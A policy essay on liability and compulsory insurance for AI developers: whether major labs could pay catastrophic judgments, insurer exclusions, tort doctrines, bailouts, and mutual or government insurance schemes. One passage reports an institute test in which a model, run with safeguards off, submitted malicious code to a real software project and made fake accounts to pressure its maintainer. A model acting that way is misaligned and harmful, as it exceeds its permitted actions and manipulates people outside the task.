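Lawyers have made it harder for insurers to learn from cyberattacks. After a breach, the insurer often supplies lawyers to oversee the investigation. These lawyers sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards were in place, because people suing the client could use that information. This may reduce the damages from that breach, but it also keeps the insurer from learning which safeguards would have prevented it.

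Schwarcz and Wolff's case rests on how the market developed and does not compare cyberattack rates at insured and uninsured companies. Insurers have had some influence, since many now require multi-factor authentication, encryption and firewalls. But without better evidence about which measures work, they may be requiring the wrong ones. Schwarcz and Wolff think that twenty years ago governments should have required companies to report attacks instead of expecting insurers to gather the data.

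### When insurers work as regulators

Legal scholars disagree about these cases. In *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue compared insurers to regulators, because they set standards and monitor behaviour, and to courts, because they investigate harm and decide who caused it. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz gave a sceptical reply in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022). In Trout's summary of the sceptics' examples, insurers have charged too little in order to win customers, failed to coordinate, and encouraged clients to tick boxes or hide information instead of becoming safer.

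Both sides accept that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but they disagree about how often and under what conditions. Trout tries to settle the dispute by treating how much harm could be reduced and whether insurers can reduce it as separate questions. He finds the most room for improvement in catastrophes that hurt third parties, and much less in small accidents and harm to customers. Whether insurers succeed depends on the kind of client, risk, insurer and market. Trout favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, partly because it would not have to compete for clients by being lenient with them.

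The studies support part of this. Tank owners and small drillers endangered other people's water and often could not have paid for the damage. Both groups caused less pollution when the price of their insurance depended on their risk. Insurers could assess that risk cheaply, from the age of a tank or a firm's record, and the price differences were large enough to change what owners and drillers did. Coal mine premiums also depended partly on risk, but they could not make it worthwhile for a mine owner to supervise every miner.

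The effect also depended on what the insured party had at stake beforehand. Michigan's owners were already insured, so the change gave them a reason to prevent leaks without adding moral hazard. Texas drillers remained responsible for whatever their bond company paid out. Previously uninsured drivers who bought policies passed the insurer a risk they had been carrying themselves, and of the three groups, only they seem to have become less careful. A law that requires insurance is therefore safer if it leaves some of the loss with the firm, as a deductible or a bond does.

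The best evidence that insurance prevents harm comes from frequent accidents, but Trout sees the greatest need for it in catastrophes that may never have happened before. Michigan had about 1,600 leaks a year in the early 1990s, so an insurer could quickly learn which tanks were dangerous. An insurer covering those catastrophes would have to rely on inspections and engineering judgement, as nuclear insurers do. Too few reactors have had serious accidents to measure whether nuclear insurers' inspections helped.

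## What AI developers could pay for today

Insurers have so far sold AI developers little cover for catastrophes. The compensation victims could collect today therefore depends mostly on how much money the developer has and whether a court would award them damages.

### The $20 billion test

In 2025 Trout asked whether the main AI developers could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion. He chose that figure because it is about the most cover a company can buy from commercial insurers. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear plants, pay a few billion dollars, and some companies hold several. Because the figure is based on available insurance, Trout did not have to estimate how much damage AI might do. A developer that could pay $20 billion could still be unable to pay for a larger disaster.

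Trout concluded that the large technology groups, such as Google's parent Alphabet, would pass easily, since each had net assets worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably fail. Their assets were mostly software, know-how and skilled staff. Creditors can't seize staff, who in California are free to join a competitor. He was less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which might have been able to raise the money from investors.

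Anthropic's position has changed the most. Trout put its annualised revenue at about $2 billion and its valuation at about $60 billion. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports revenue of $17 billion and an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. She reports that the company had $146.6 billion available at the end of September, including a credit line that lenders might not honour after a disaster. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the money on hand at $131 billion. A $20 billion judgment would use up less than a sixth of that $131 billion.

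The company then sold shares to the public in November, raising more than $81.3 billion according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). Some of this may have gone to earlier investors, because existing shareholders were also due to sell shares and keep the proceeds, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Victims of a later accident could not normally recover money paid to those investors.

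Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but this matters little to how much it could pay for harm. Mowshowitz explains that nearly all of the loss came from notes that investors can exchange for shares. As the company's value rose, accounting rules required it to record the notes as a larger debt, though no cash left the business.

OpenAI is also growing, but it loses far more. Its third-quarter revenue was about $10 billion (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*) and its operating loss for the same three months was $10.9 billion (Landymore, 2026, *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*), so it spent roughly $2 for every $1 it took in. As a private company, it does not have to publish its cash balance. But in March 2026 it announced that investors were putting in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, with some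 of the money to follow in instalments, so it could probably pay $20 billion today.

Alphabet had revenue of more than $400 billion in 2025 and has made over $100 billion a year in profit since 2024. A $20 billion judgment would cost it less than a fifth of a year's profit. Mistral, a much smaller French company, releases many of its models as open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Investors valued it at €11.7 billion in September 2025, so even selling the whole company at that price would not have raised $20 billion.

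The table adds a $100 billion liability, the size of the accident in the earlier worked example. The answers are judgements based on these figures.

| Developer | Finances | Could it pay $20 billion? | Could it pay $100 billion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet (Google) | Profit of over $100 billion a year | Yes | Probably, over several years |
| Anthropic | $131 billion on hand before its share sale | Yes | Perhaps, if it kept its customers |
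| OpenAI | Loss of $10.9 billion in one quarter, $122 billion funding round in March | Probably | Probably not without new investors |
| Mistral | Valued at €11.7 billion in 2025 | No | No |

Three of the four developers now pass Trout's test, which would have seemed an optimistic forecast in 2025, but none of them could pay $1 trillion out of current funds.

### Money that could be gone before the judgment

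The test measures what a developer could pay on the day of the accident, but victims usually wait much longer to be paid. BP reached its main settlement five years after the Gulf spill. At its current rate of loss, OpenAI would use up $20 billion in less than six months.

Anthropic loses much less, but its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The payments extend over roughly two decades, so if customers left after an accident, revenue would fall at once while many of these bills would continue.

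The suppliers would also compete with victims in a bankruptcy. Suppose a developer failed with $50 billion left, owing $100 billion to accident victims and $200 billion to suppliers for broken contracts. If none of them held collateral, each would receive one-sixth of what it was owed, and victims would get about $17 billion. Without the suppliers' claims, victims would get the full $50 billion. Anthropic's suppliers could not claim anything like $895 billion, because bankruptcy law limits claims for broken leases and suppliers must subtract what they earn by renting their computers to someone else. Google would still be among the largest claimants, since Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend $121.3 billion on Google's cloud service.

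How much an AI developer could pay also depends on its company structure. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI business xAI, raised $85.7 billion from a share sale in June, according to Inquisitr. But if SpaceX kept its AI work in a separate subsidiary, limited liability would usually prevent victims from claiming that money.

### Why a valuation does not pay victims

Anthropic's valuation is more than ten times its cash, but the company can't use its valuation to pay victims. A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares, and those shares belong to investors. The company gets money from shares only when it sells new ones.

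The share price can also change quickly. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. They opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, which valued it at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). By the end of the day they had fallen to just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which cut the valuation by about $260 billion in a few hours even though there had been no accident.

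At $97 a share, Anthropic could raise $100 billion by issuing about 1 billion new shares, or 6% of the roughly 18 billion that the valuation implies. If a disaster cut the price to $10, the company would need to issue 10 billion. It also might not find enough buyers at any price, because their money would go to accident victims instead of into the business.

A high valuation gives owners more to lose in a disaster, but Trout doubts that money at stake has much influence on the people in charge. He guesses that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Elon Musk would behave differently if he had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the race for market share does more to weaken safety, since an unprofitable start-up is more likely to fail by falling behind its rivals than by causing a catastrophe. He admits that this is an intuition about two executives.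 It fits OpenAI, which depends on investors' confidence, better than Alphabet.

### What insurers cover

Most business liability policies date from before generative AI and don't mention it. Brokers generally expect these policies to pay for small AI accidents, such as a chatbot that invents a company rule, and courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour. But more than 60 insurers applied in 2026 to exclude AI from future policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests.

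Approved exclusions are optional, and insurers might not use them for every client. CSIS expects exclusions to become normal as businesses renew their policies, and warns that in the worst case this could halt AI adoption. The warning seems too strong, because many companies already use technology they can't fully insure. The more immediate danger is that a business using AI could injure third parties and have neither the insurance nor the money to pay them.

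Insurers have good reason to be nervous about covering AI, because they can't easily see which models a client uses or how carefully it uses them, and because many clients could claim at once. A fire insurer can expect only a few of its clients' buildings to burn down in a year, but if most of an AI insurer's clients relied on the same model, one fault could affect them all on the same day.

Existing insurance policies mostly don't cover catastrophes. Trout finds it almost certain that they exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. If a developer's model helped someone black out a city, the developer's insurance would probably not pay. Policies also limit what the insurer pays for a single error. If the limit is $5 million and one error leads to 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million for all of them combined.

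A few specialist insurers now sell policies specifically for AI, but CSIS puts their highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per client. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage in total, which would pay 1.5% of a $20 billion claim.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its share sale that a catastrophic incident could exceed the capacity or expertise of any one insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). It also warned that its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026).

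*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) discusses the company's warning about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies fill prospectuses with warnings because investors can sue over undisclosed risks, so this one is weak evidence of how likely such a disaster is. The statement about insurance is better evidence, because Anthropic knows what its policies cover and has good reason to look well insured.

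In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers after it downloaded their books from pirate libraries. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance did not cover the full settlement, and CSIS describes the company as paying from its own balance sheet. The settlement equaled about nine months of revenue at the rate Trout recorded in 2025, but only eight days of revenue by the third quarter of 2026.

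The settlement shows that a developer can pay a large group of third parties without going bankrupt. But the claimants had two unusual advantages that someone injured by a cyberattack would not have. They could show which books the company had copied, and copyright law sets a minimum payment for each infringed work, so they did not have to prove what each copy had cost them.

Sellers also notes that the prospectus discloses indemnities, or promises to cover another party's losses, that have no limit. An indemnity can protect a business that is sued over a developer's model, but if the developer became insolvent, the business and the people injured would have claims on the same money.

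Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as those of shareholders. Under Delaware law, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so it gives accident victims no additional claim.

### What victims could claim in court

Someone who sues a developer for negligence has to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and that its carelessness caused their loss. American courts have settled little of this for AI, and few precedents establish how careful a developer has to be. A researcher quoted in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) said it is still unclear whether developers are legally responsible for securing their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models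 to do.

If a criminal misuses a model to write an attack program, the developer can argue that the criminal caused the damage. Courts often accept this argument, but not if the crime was foreseeable and the defendant should have guarded against it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its most capable models could help people pursue dangerous weapons and that its safeguards might fail. A company that has published such a warning would find it hard to argue that the misuse was unforeseeable.

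Many victims of a cyberattack might recover nothing, even from a developer that could afford to pay. In most states, a person who loses money but suffers no injury or property damage usually cannot recover the loss from a stranger who was merely negligent. If an AI agent shut down a payment network for a week, shops that lost sales might have no claim against the developer.

Product liability law may suit some victims better, because they can sue over a defective product without proving carelessness in the ordinary way. Courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product claims proceed against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court ruled on the point. The European Union's new product liability rules, due to apply to products sold after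 9 December 2026, treat software as a product and cover death, injury, damaged property and lost data. They exclude open-source software that a developer supplies outside any commercial activity.

Open-weight models are the hardest case. A user can remove the safeguards, retrain the model and run it on a private computer, so the developer has no logs and can't switch it off. An investigator might identify the original model but not who changed it. Developers usually disclaim liability in the licence, which may bind the people who download the model but not a stranger they harm. That stranger would still have to show that the developer was careless to release the model, and might then find that the developer had little money or was in a country that would not enforce the judgment.

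State safety laws add little compensation for people harmed by AI. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The state receives the penalty, and the law gives injured people no new right to sue. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in 2027, is similar, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

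These laws could help victims indirectly. A developer that ignored its own published safety plan would find it harder to persuade a jury that it took reasonable care, and an incident report could preserve evidence. Neither law caps what a developer owes in an ordinary lawsuit, though some lawmakers have proposed exemptions that would.

### Who bore the cost in 2026

Few incidents so far have harmed third parties enough to strain a developer's finances. One near miss came in July, when the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted, so the only loss to outsiders was probably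 the maintainer's time.

If the code had spread, victims could have sued Anthropic, which had built the model, or the institute, which had chosen to run it on the open internet with safeguards off. Each could have blamed the other, and British taxpayers would have paid any damages against the institute.

After Anthropic disclosed a breach in October, a new federal task force called the Super Intelligence Force warned the whole industry. Eastland reports that the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", or face unspecified consequences. Political pressure can get a rich company to promise money, as it did when BP promised $20 billion, but an injured person cannot enforce a task force's statement in court.

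The largest loss came later that month, when hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The thieves hijacked one of Binance's AI tools, but the security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the other steps in the attack needed no AI.

The loss fell first on Binance, which is unlikely to recover damages from North Korea. If an outside company made the model behind the tool, Binance could win damages from that company only by showing that a fault in the model caused the theft, even though the thieves had also spent months preparing and Binance had decided what the tool could do. The loss is 21 times OpenAI's reported insurance, so a developer with the same coverage would have to pay most of a successful claim of this size from its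 own funds.

### Would the government step in?

Large banks are the best-known case of companies whose owners and lenders expected a rescue. In 1984, after the American government rescued Continental Illinois, a senior regulator told Congress that the government would not let the eleven largest banks fail. The economists Maureen O'Hara and Wayne Shaw later found that the share prices of the banks thought to be among the eleven rose by about 1.3% on average.

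Such expectations can also weaken. The GAO reported in 2014 that large banks had borrowed more cheaply than small ones during the 2008 crisis, but that this advantage had shrunk or reversed by 2013. By then, Congress had created a procedure for closing a large bank at its creditors' expense, though banks had also become safer for other reasons. Investors could likewise check whether AI developers borrow more cheaply than their finances justify.

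American officials have spoken against rescuing AI developers. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a government "backstop" for the loans that pay for its computing, and withdrew the word after criticism. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI, because other developers would take a failed company's place. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has since supported holding developers financially responsible for the safety of their products. That also counts against a rescue, although it isn't a promise to refuse one.

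Sacks's argument holds if a single company fails because its business does poorly. Customers can move to another model more easily than Tokyo could find another electricity supplier, and a new owner could keep a bankrupt developer's models running. The argument is weaker if an accident frightens investors away from every developer at once, or if hospitals and government departments can't switch in time. A large developer's failure would also hurt the companies building data centres for it, and their lenders, because of its computing commitments.

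Promises of this kind are hard to keep in a crisis. The US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail on 15 September 2008, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend the insurer AIG up to $85 billion.

Even a government rescue might not help accident victims. In 2009 the US government saved General Motors by putting in about $50 billion and moving its good assets into a new company. The new company accepted liability for future crashes involving cars the old one had made, but people already injured had to claim against what remained of the old company, which could not pay them in full.

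Eleven days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress limited the airlines' liability to roughly the amount of their insurance and created a public fund for the injured and the families of the dead. Those who applied had to give up most of their rights to sue. The fund paid out about $7 billion of taxpayers' money. If terrorists used an AI model to kill thousands of people, its developer could ask for the same treatment. The airlines had a stronger case than the developer would, because the attackers had destroyed their aircraft and killed their crews, and nobody had warned investors in a prospectus that such an attack might happen.

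## The case for and against compulsory insurance for AI developers

Several writers propose requiring AI developers to arrange in advance to pay for disasters, as owners of nuclear reactors and oil tankers must, so that victims would not depend on a bailout. They disagree about how much cover to require, who should sell it and how much safer it would make AI.

Some advocates of compulsory insurance could profit from such a law. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), helps insurers price AI risks and has raised $40 million (Neely 2026, *AIUC $40m*). Two of its founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, wrote the most recent proposal with Trout. Trout says that he finished the research for his main paper before he joined the company and that it did not fund the work. The law professor Gabriel Weil and the political scientist Daniel Carpenter, who have made their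 own proposals, work at universities, as do the sceptics Schwarcz and Wolff.

### A broad duty or a narrow one

Trout compares two ways of writing the law and prefers the narrow one.

| | Broad duty | Narrow duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must insure | Many developers and businesses that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Specific catastrophes |
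| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion |
| Exclusions | Insurers may exclude catastrophes | None for infrastructure failure or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
| Who may sell it | Any insurer, including one the developer owns | Independent insurers with a high rating for financial strength |

He expects that a broad duty to insure would be easy to introduce but would achieve little. Insurers would compete for the new business with low premiums and learn about the risks only as claims came in. Each would sell many small policies, so none would have enough money at stake to employ people solely to study how an AI disaster might happen.

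The largest developers would probably use a "pure captive", an insurance company that covers only its own parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives. If Alphabet paid premiums to one, the money would stay within the group and no outsider would have a reason to inspect its models. Trout would therefore bar captives. He also opposes letting developers hold a minimum amount of assets instead of buying insurance.

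Under the narrow duty, developers would have difficulty finding an insurer. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the policy limit. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. The government would therefore have to get a new insurer started.

Trout's first choice is a mutual insurer owned by the developers. It would return any surplus to its members, and they could lend it engineers who understand the models. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, proposes that the mutual enforce safety standards, organise peer reviews of members' incidents, and pool money for safety research. If developers refused to set up a mutual, Trout would have the government threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool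 that regulators can force insurers to join. He expects this pool to charge more than a mutual and do less to prevent losses.

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, an earlier article by Trout, Dattani and Kvist in Transformer, offers America's first fire mutual as a model. Benjamin Franklin founded it in Philadelphia in 1752, and it encouraged people to build in brick. But a fire insurer covers many houses and can see from the street whether each one is brick, while an AI mutual might have five members, with products that even their own engineers don't fully understand.

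Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, notes that American law exempts insurers from many antitrust rules but not from the rule against boycotts, so a mutual insurer could not arbitrarily exclude a developer. This protects newcomers, but it also weakens the mutual's strongest threat, expulsion, because a member expelled for unsafe practices could sue and call the expulsion a boycott.

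Trout would combine the duty to insure with strict liability. If developers are liable only for negligence, an insurer can reduce claims by hiring good lawyers or by discouraging safety research that would raise the standard courts expect. Under strict liability, it has to reduce claims by reducing harm. In his paper on the nuclear precedent, Trout proposes applying strict liability to near misses as well as disasters and making the developer the only party liable.

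### Insurers as safety inspectors

Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, discusses insurance as part of a dispute over who should check developers' safety. Several recent bills would give the job to private auditors whom the developers choose and pay. Weil compares this with the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks could shop around for the agency that gave their securities the best rating. An auditor that approves a dangerous model risks its reputation and licence, while an insurer that covered the model would also have to pay claims if it caused harm.

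Weil's precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in 1894 with money from fire insurers. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, which Weil argues works because their customers are usually the people a faulty appliance would hurt. But AI can do much of its harm to third parties, so customers have less reason to demand a strict test.

Weil would require developers to insure only the "insurable layer", meaning losses that private capital could pay. He concedes that premiums would be a poor guide to the risk of larger losses. An insurer with $5 billion in assets loses the same $5 billion whether a disaster costs $10 billion or $1 trillion, so it has no reason to charge for the difference. He would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks.

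He also argues that precautions against insurable losses, such as protecting models from theft and monitoring AI agents, would make the worst disasters less likely too. That is plausible for security failures, but less so for a model that behaves well for millions of users and helps one of them make a biological weapon, because the insurer would get no warning from ordinary claims.

Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages for near misses, in proportion to the disaster that almost happened. A developer that ran a 1% risk of a $100 billion disaster might owe $1 billion even if nobody was badly hurt. In states that forbid insurance against punitive damages, the developer would have to pay this itself, which would limit moral hazard.

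### Estimates of disasters that haven't happened

Carpenter and his two co-authors want the government to copy the Treasury's yearly terrorism exercise, but they do not propose compulsory insurance. In the exercise, the Treasury describes an imaginary attack and insurers estimate what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury gives the coordinates of the crash and assumes the cloud service returns within a week. An earlier scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, produced estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

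All but the smallest insurers must take part, and more than 90% respond. The whole terrorism programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year, so an AI version would be cheap. Carpenter and his co-authors admit that AI disasters could be much larger and less predictable than plane crashes, and that one AI disaster might set off others.

A premium depends on both the size of a loss and its probability, and this exercise estimates only the size. Even if insurers agreed that an AI-assisted attack on hospitals would cost $30 billion, the expected annual loss would be $3 million if the yearly chance of an attack were one in 10,000, and $300 million if it were one in 100. The estimate would help most in deciding how much cover to require.

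### The government as insurer of last resort

Some disasters would cost more than private insurers or developers could pay. Trout (2024) proposes covering these through a compulsory AI Disaster Insurance Program run by the government. Any developer training a model above a certain size would pay a risk-based fee for each training run. The federal government charges no such fee for its terrorism cover.

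The government would set the fee by surveying experts, including the developers' own. To encourage honest answers, it would also ask each expert to predict what the others will say, and reward answers that are more common than the group predicted. The fees would help pay for safety research, which might lower the risk and therefore later fees.

Suppose experts put the chance that a training run leads to a $1 trillion disaster at one in 10,000. A fee equal to the expected harm would be $100 million. Ten such runs a year would bring in $1 billion, so the programme would need 1,000 years to collect the cost of one disaster, even if it spent nothing on research. Taxpayers would pay nearly all the cost of a disaster. The fee would therefore work more as a Pigouvian tax on expected harm than as a fund for victims, and its accuracy would depend on the risk estimate. An estimate of one in a million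 would give a fee of $1 million, and one in 1,000 would give a fee of $1 billion.

### What $2 billion of cover would add

Trout's minimum would do little for the victims of the richest developers. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand at the end of September, and a $2 billion policy would increase what it could pay by less than 2%. If the premium were 10% of the limit, the policy would cost $200 million a year, about one day of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue.

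A developer that could pay the $2 billion itself might even take less care if it were insured, because it would bear less of the loss, a problem known as moral hazard. The case for the narrow duty therefore depends on whether the insurer can make developers safer than they would be if they had to pay for the harm themselves.

Trout thinks compulsory insurance can make developers more careful, because he doubts that exposure to liability does much to influence companies racing for customers. He also expects the most successful developers to be those that most underestimate the risks, since companies that took the risks more seriously would have moved more slowly. An optimistic founder can ignore an uncertain future loss, but a premium is a bill due this year. Trout's case would be stronger if the policy carried a large deductible, so that developers still bore part of any loss. Weil asks for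 cost-sharing for this reason.

### Five developers in one pool

The nuclear pool provides about $16 billion for one accident. If five AI developers set up a pool of the same size, each would owe $3.2 billion after a disaster at any of them, which is 20 times the basic charge of $158 million per reactor. OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter averaged about $3.2 billion every four weeks. For Mistral, the charge would be about a quarter of its 2025 valuation.

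A small pool gives its members better incentives than a large one. Suppose a developer could spend $50 million a year on a precaution that cut its expected harm by $100 million a year. In a pool of five with equal shares, the developer would save $20 million, while the owner of one reactor in a pool of 95 would save about $1 million from the same reduction. Neither saving would justify the cost. But the other four developers would save $80 million between them, so they would have good reason to insist on the precaution through a mutual insurer.

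Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes a related plan called shared residual liability, under which developers would jointly owe whatever damages a failed competitor could not pay. This would encourage developers to monitor each other. Because the company at fault would still pay first, it would have a stronger incentive to prevent harm than if all developers split the damages equally.

A pool of five is fragile, however. If two members went bankrupt, the other three would each owe $5.3 billion instead of $3.2 billion. If two reactors left the nuclear pool, the remaining owners would owe only about $3 million more per reactor.

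The worst case is a failure that hits all five developers at once. They might all rely on the same open-source software, or attackers might find a trick that defeats the safeguards on every company's models. Suppose each developer's models caused $16 billion of harm, or $80 billion in all. If the pool paid out only once, victims would receive 20% of their losses. If members owed $3.2 billion for each of the five accidents, each would pay $16 billion, the same as it would have owed without a pool.

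Shared failures also make insurance more expensive, even if the average loss stays the same. Suppose each of five developers has a 1% chance each year of causing $16 billion of harm, and one insurer covers them all and holds the money in advance. Expected claims are $160 million a year per developer. If the failures are independent, the chance of two or more in one year is only about 0.1%, so the insurer could manage with $16 billion. If they always happen together, it needs $80 billion. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their money at risk, each developer's annual premium rises from about $420 million to $1.44 billion.

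Insurers of the businesses that use AI face the same problem. Making the developer alone liable would combine thousands of claims over one faulty model into one large claim. An insurer could anticipate that claim more easily, but the total loss would be no smaller. Both CSIS and Weil propose that the government share the largest losses, as it does for terrorism.

### No record of losses

In 2025 the Geneva Association, a research body for the insurance industry, assessed generative AI against nine standard conditions for an insurable risk. According to CSIS, AI clearly failed three, raised significant concerns on five and passed one. Losses have no obvious limit, and clients know far more about their own systems than insurers do. The cost of a typical claim is also unknown. Air Canada lost C$812 when its chatbot gave a customer wrong information, while Anthropic's copyright settlement cost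 $1.5 billion.

Weil answers that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to offer cover, and can charge more when it is unsure. Insurers covered satellites before any satellite had a loss history. For AI, they could base the premium on how much computing power a developer used in training, how its models did in safety tests and how widely it deployed them. A developer that was hard to assess would pay more, which would give it a reason to become more transparent.

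Trout adds that AI is easier to test than a reactor, because experts can cheaply attack a live model to find its weaknesses. He also argues that nuclear insurers in the 1970s priced their risk well with very little data. They estimated one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, while a government study's estimate was one per 20,000. He says the insurers got the order of magnitude right.

That comparison is weaker than it looks. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years with one core meltdown at a large commercial plant, Three Mile Island. By that count, the insurers' estimate was about ten times too high and the government's was four or five times too low. But the insurers may have included less serious incidents, plants became safer after 1979, and one meltdown is too little evidence to tell who understood the risk better. The comparison does support Weil's narrower point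 that insurers will sell cover for a risk they can't measure.

### Too little capacity

If the law required $2 billion of cover and nobody sold it, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to waive the rule. Past industries provide some evidence for both sides. Many hazardous waste sites lost their permission to operate in 1985, partly because they lacked cover. But in 1994, when the clubs that insure tankers refused to provide the guarantees required under American law, new insurers provided them.

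AI looks more like hazardous waste than oil shipping, because its insurers don't have decades of past accidents to study, as tanker insurers did. Trout says that halting AI development completely because developers couldn't get insurance would be a "pyrrhic victory". Legislators could avoid such a halt by starting the mutual insurer before insurance became compulsory, and by raising the required amount of cover in stages.

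Investors outside the insurance industry could provide some of the money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds, which regulators could require as a condition of a licence. Investors put money into a separate company, which holds it in safe assets, and the developer pays them regular interest. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the investors' money goes towards the damage.

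A $2 billion bond would set the full amount aside in advance, so the money would be available even if the developer later went bankrupt. But somebody has to define which disaster triggers payment when the bond is issued. An earthquake bond can specify a magnitude and a place, but an AI bond that covered only a cyberattack on a power grid would pay nothing after an attack on hospitals.

### Misuse, open models and foreign developers

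Insurers dislike covering crimes because criminals adapt to whatever precautions the insurer requires. Trout expects this to be less of a problem for AI insurance than for cyber insurance, since many AI accidents will involve no attacker, unless the AI systems themselves scheme against their developers. His argument is weaker for the disasters his proposed mandate would cover, because the danger there often comes from an attacker, as in a biological attack.

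*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that under nuclear law, a reactor operator remains liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate. An AI insurer could likewise require developers to protect their models against theft, and check that they do. But Price-Anderson excludes acts of war, and a similar exclusion for AI could leave victims unpaid if a foreign government stole a model and used it to cause harm.

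Open-weight models are harder to insure because, once people have downloaded a model, the insurer can't make the developer switch off a dangerous feature, and people may still be using the model after the policy expires. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make developers strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years after such a release. Its summary does not mention a duty to insure.

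The law could require a developer to buy five years of cover before releasing a model, much as a driller posts a bond before drilling. If the insurer expected $20 million of harm a year, the developer would have to pay at least $100 million for a model it planned to give away. Many developers would keep their models closed instead. That would be the right outcome if the estimate was sound, but if uncertainty inflated the estimate, the requirement would also block useful releases.

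A foreign developer might ignore the requirement. Tanker rules work on foreign owners because ships have to enter a port, where officials can check their papers, but anyone can download a model from a server abroad. A government could require cloud companies and other businesses that sell access to a model to check that its developer is insured, but this would not cover people who run the model on their own machines. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill, would require foreign AI providers to register an agent in the United States, according to congress.wiki. Victims could then serve the agent with a lawsuit, but registration would not provide money to compensate them.

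### Smaller developers

The $200 million premium, which Anthropic could earn in a day, might exceed a start-up's entire revenue. Trout would limit the duty to insure to the few companies at the frontier. If it were extended to smaller ones, he would scale the required cover to their activity. He also argues that allowing captive insurers would be worse for competition, because the largest companies would insure themselves and leave smaller firms to pay very high prices.

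Weil is less sympathetic to developers that can't afford the premium for their practices. If they have to slow down, he thinks the system is working as intended. The Texas bond rule partly supports his view, because it shifted oil production to firms with better environmental records. But bond companies could check a driller's record, while a new AI developer might pay a high premium only because the insurer had no way to judge its risk.

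In a mutual, established developers would help set a new competitor's premiums and conditions of membership. Trout points out that no single member would control the board, but members with a shared interest in keeping a competitor out could still act together to do so. This is a reason for a regulator to review the premiums and conditions.

### Insurers and regulators

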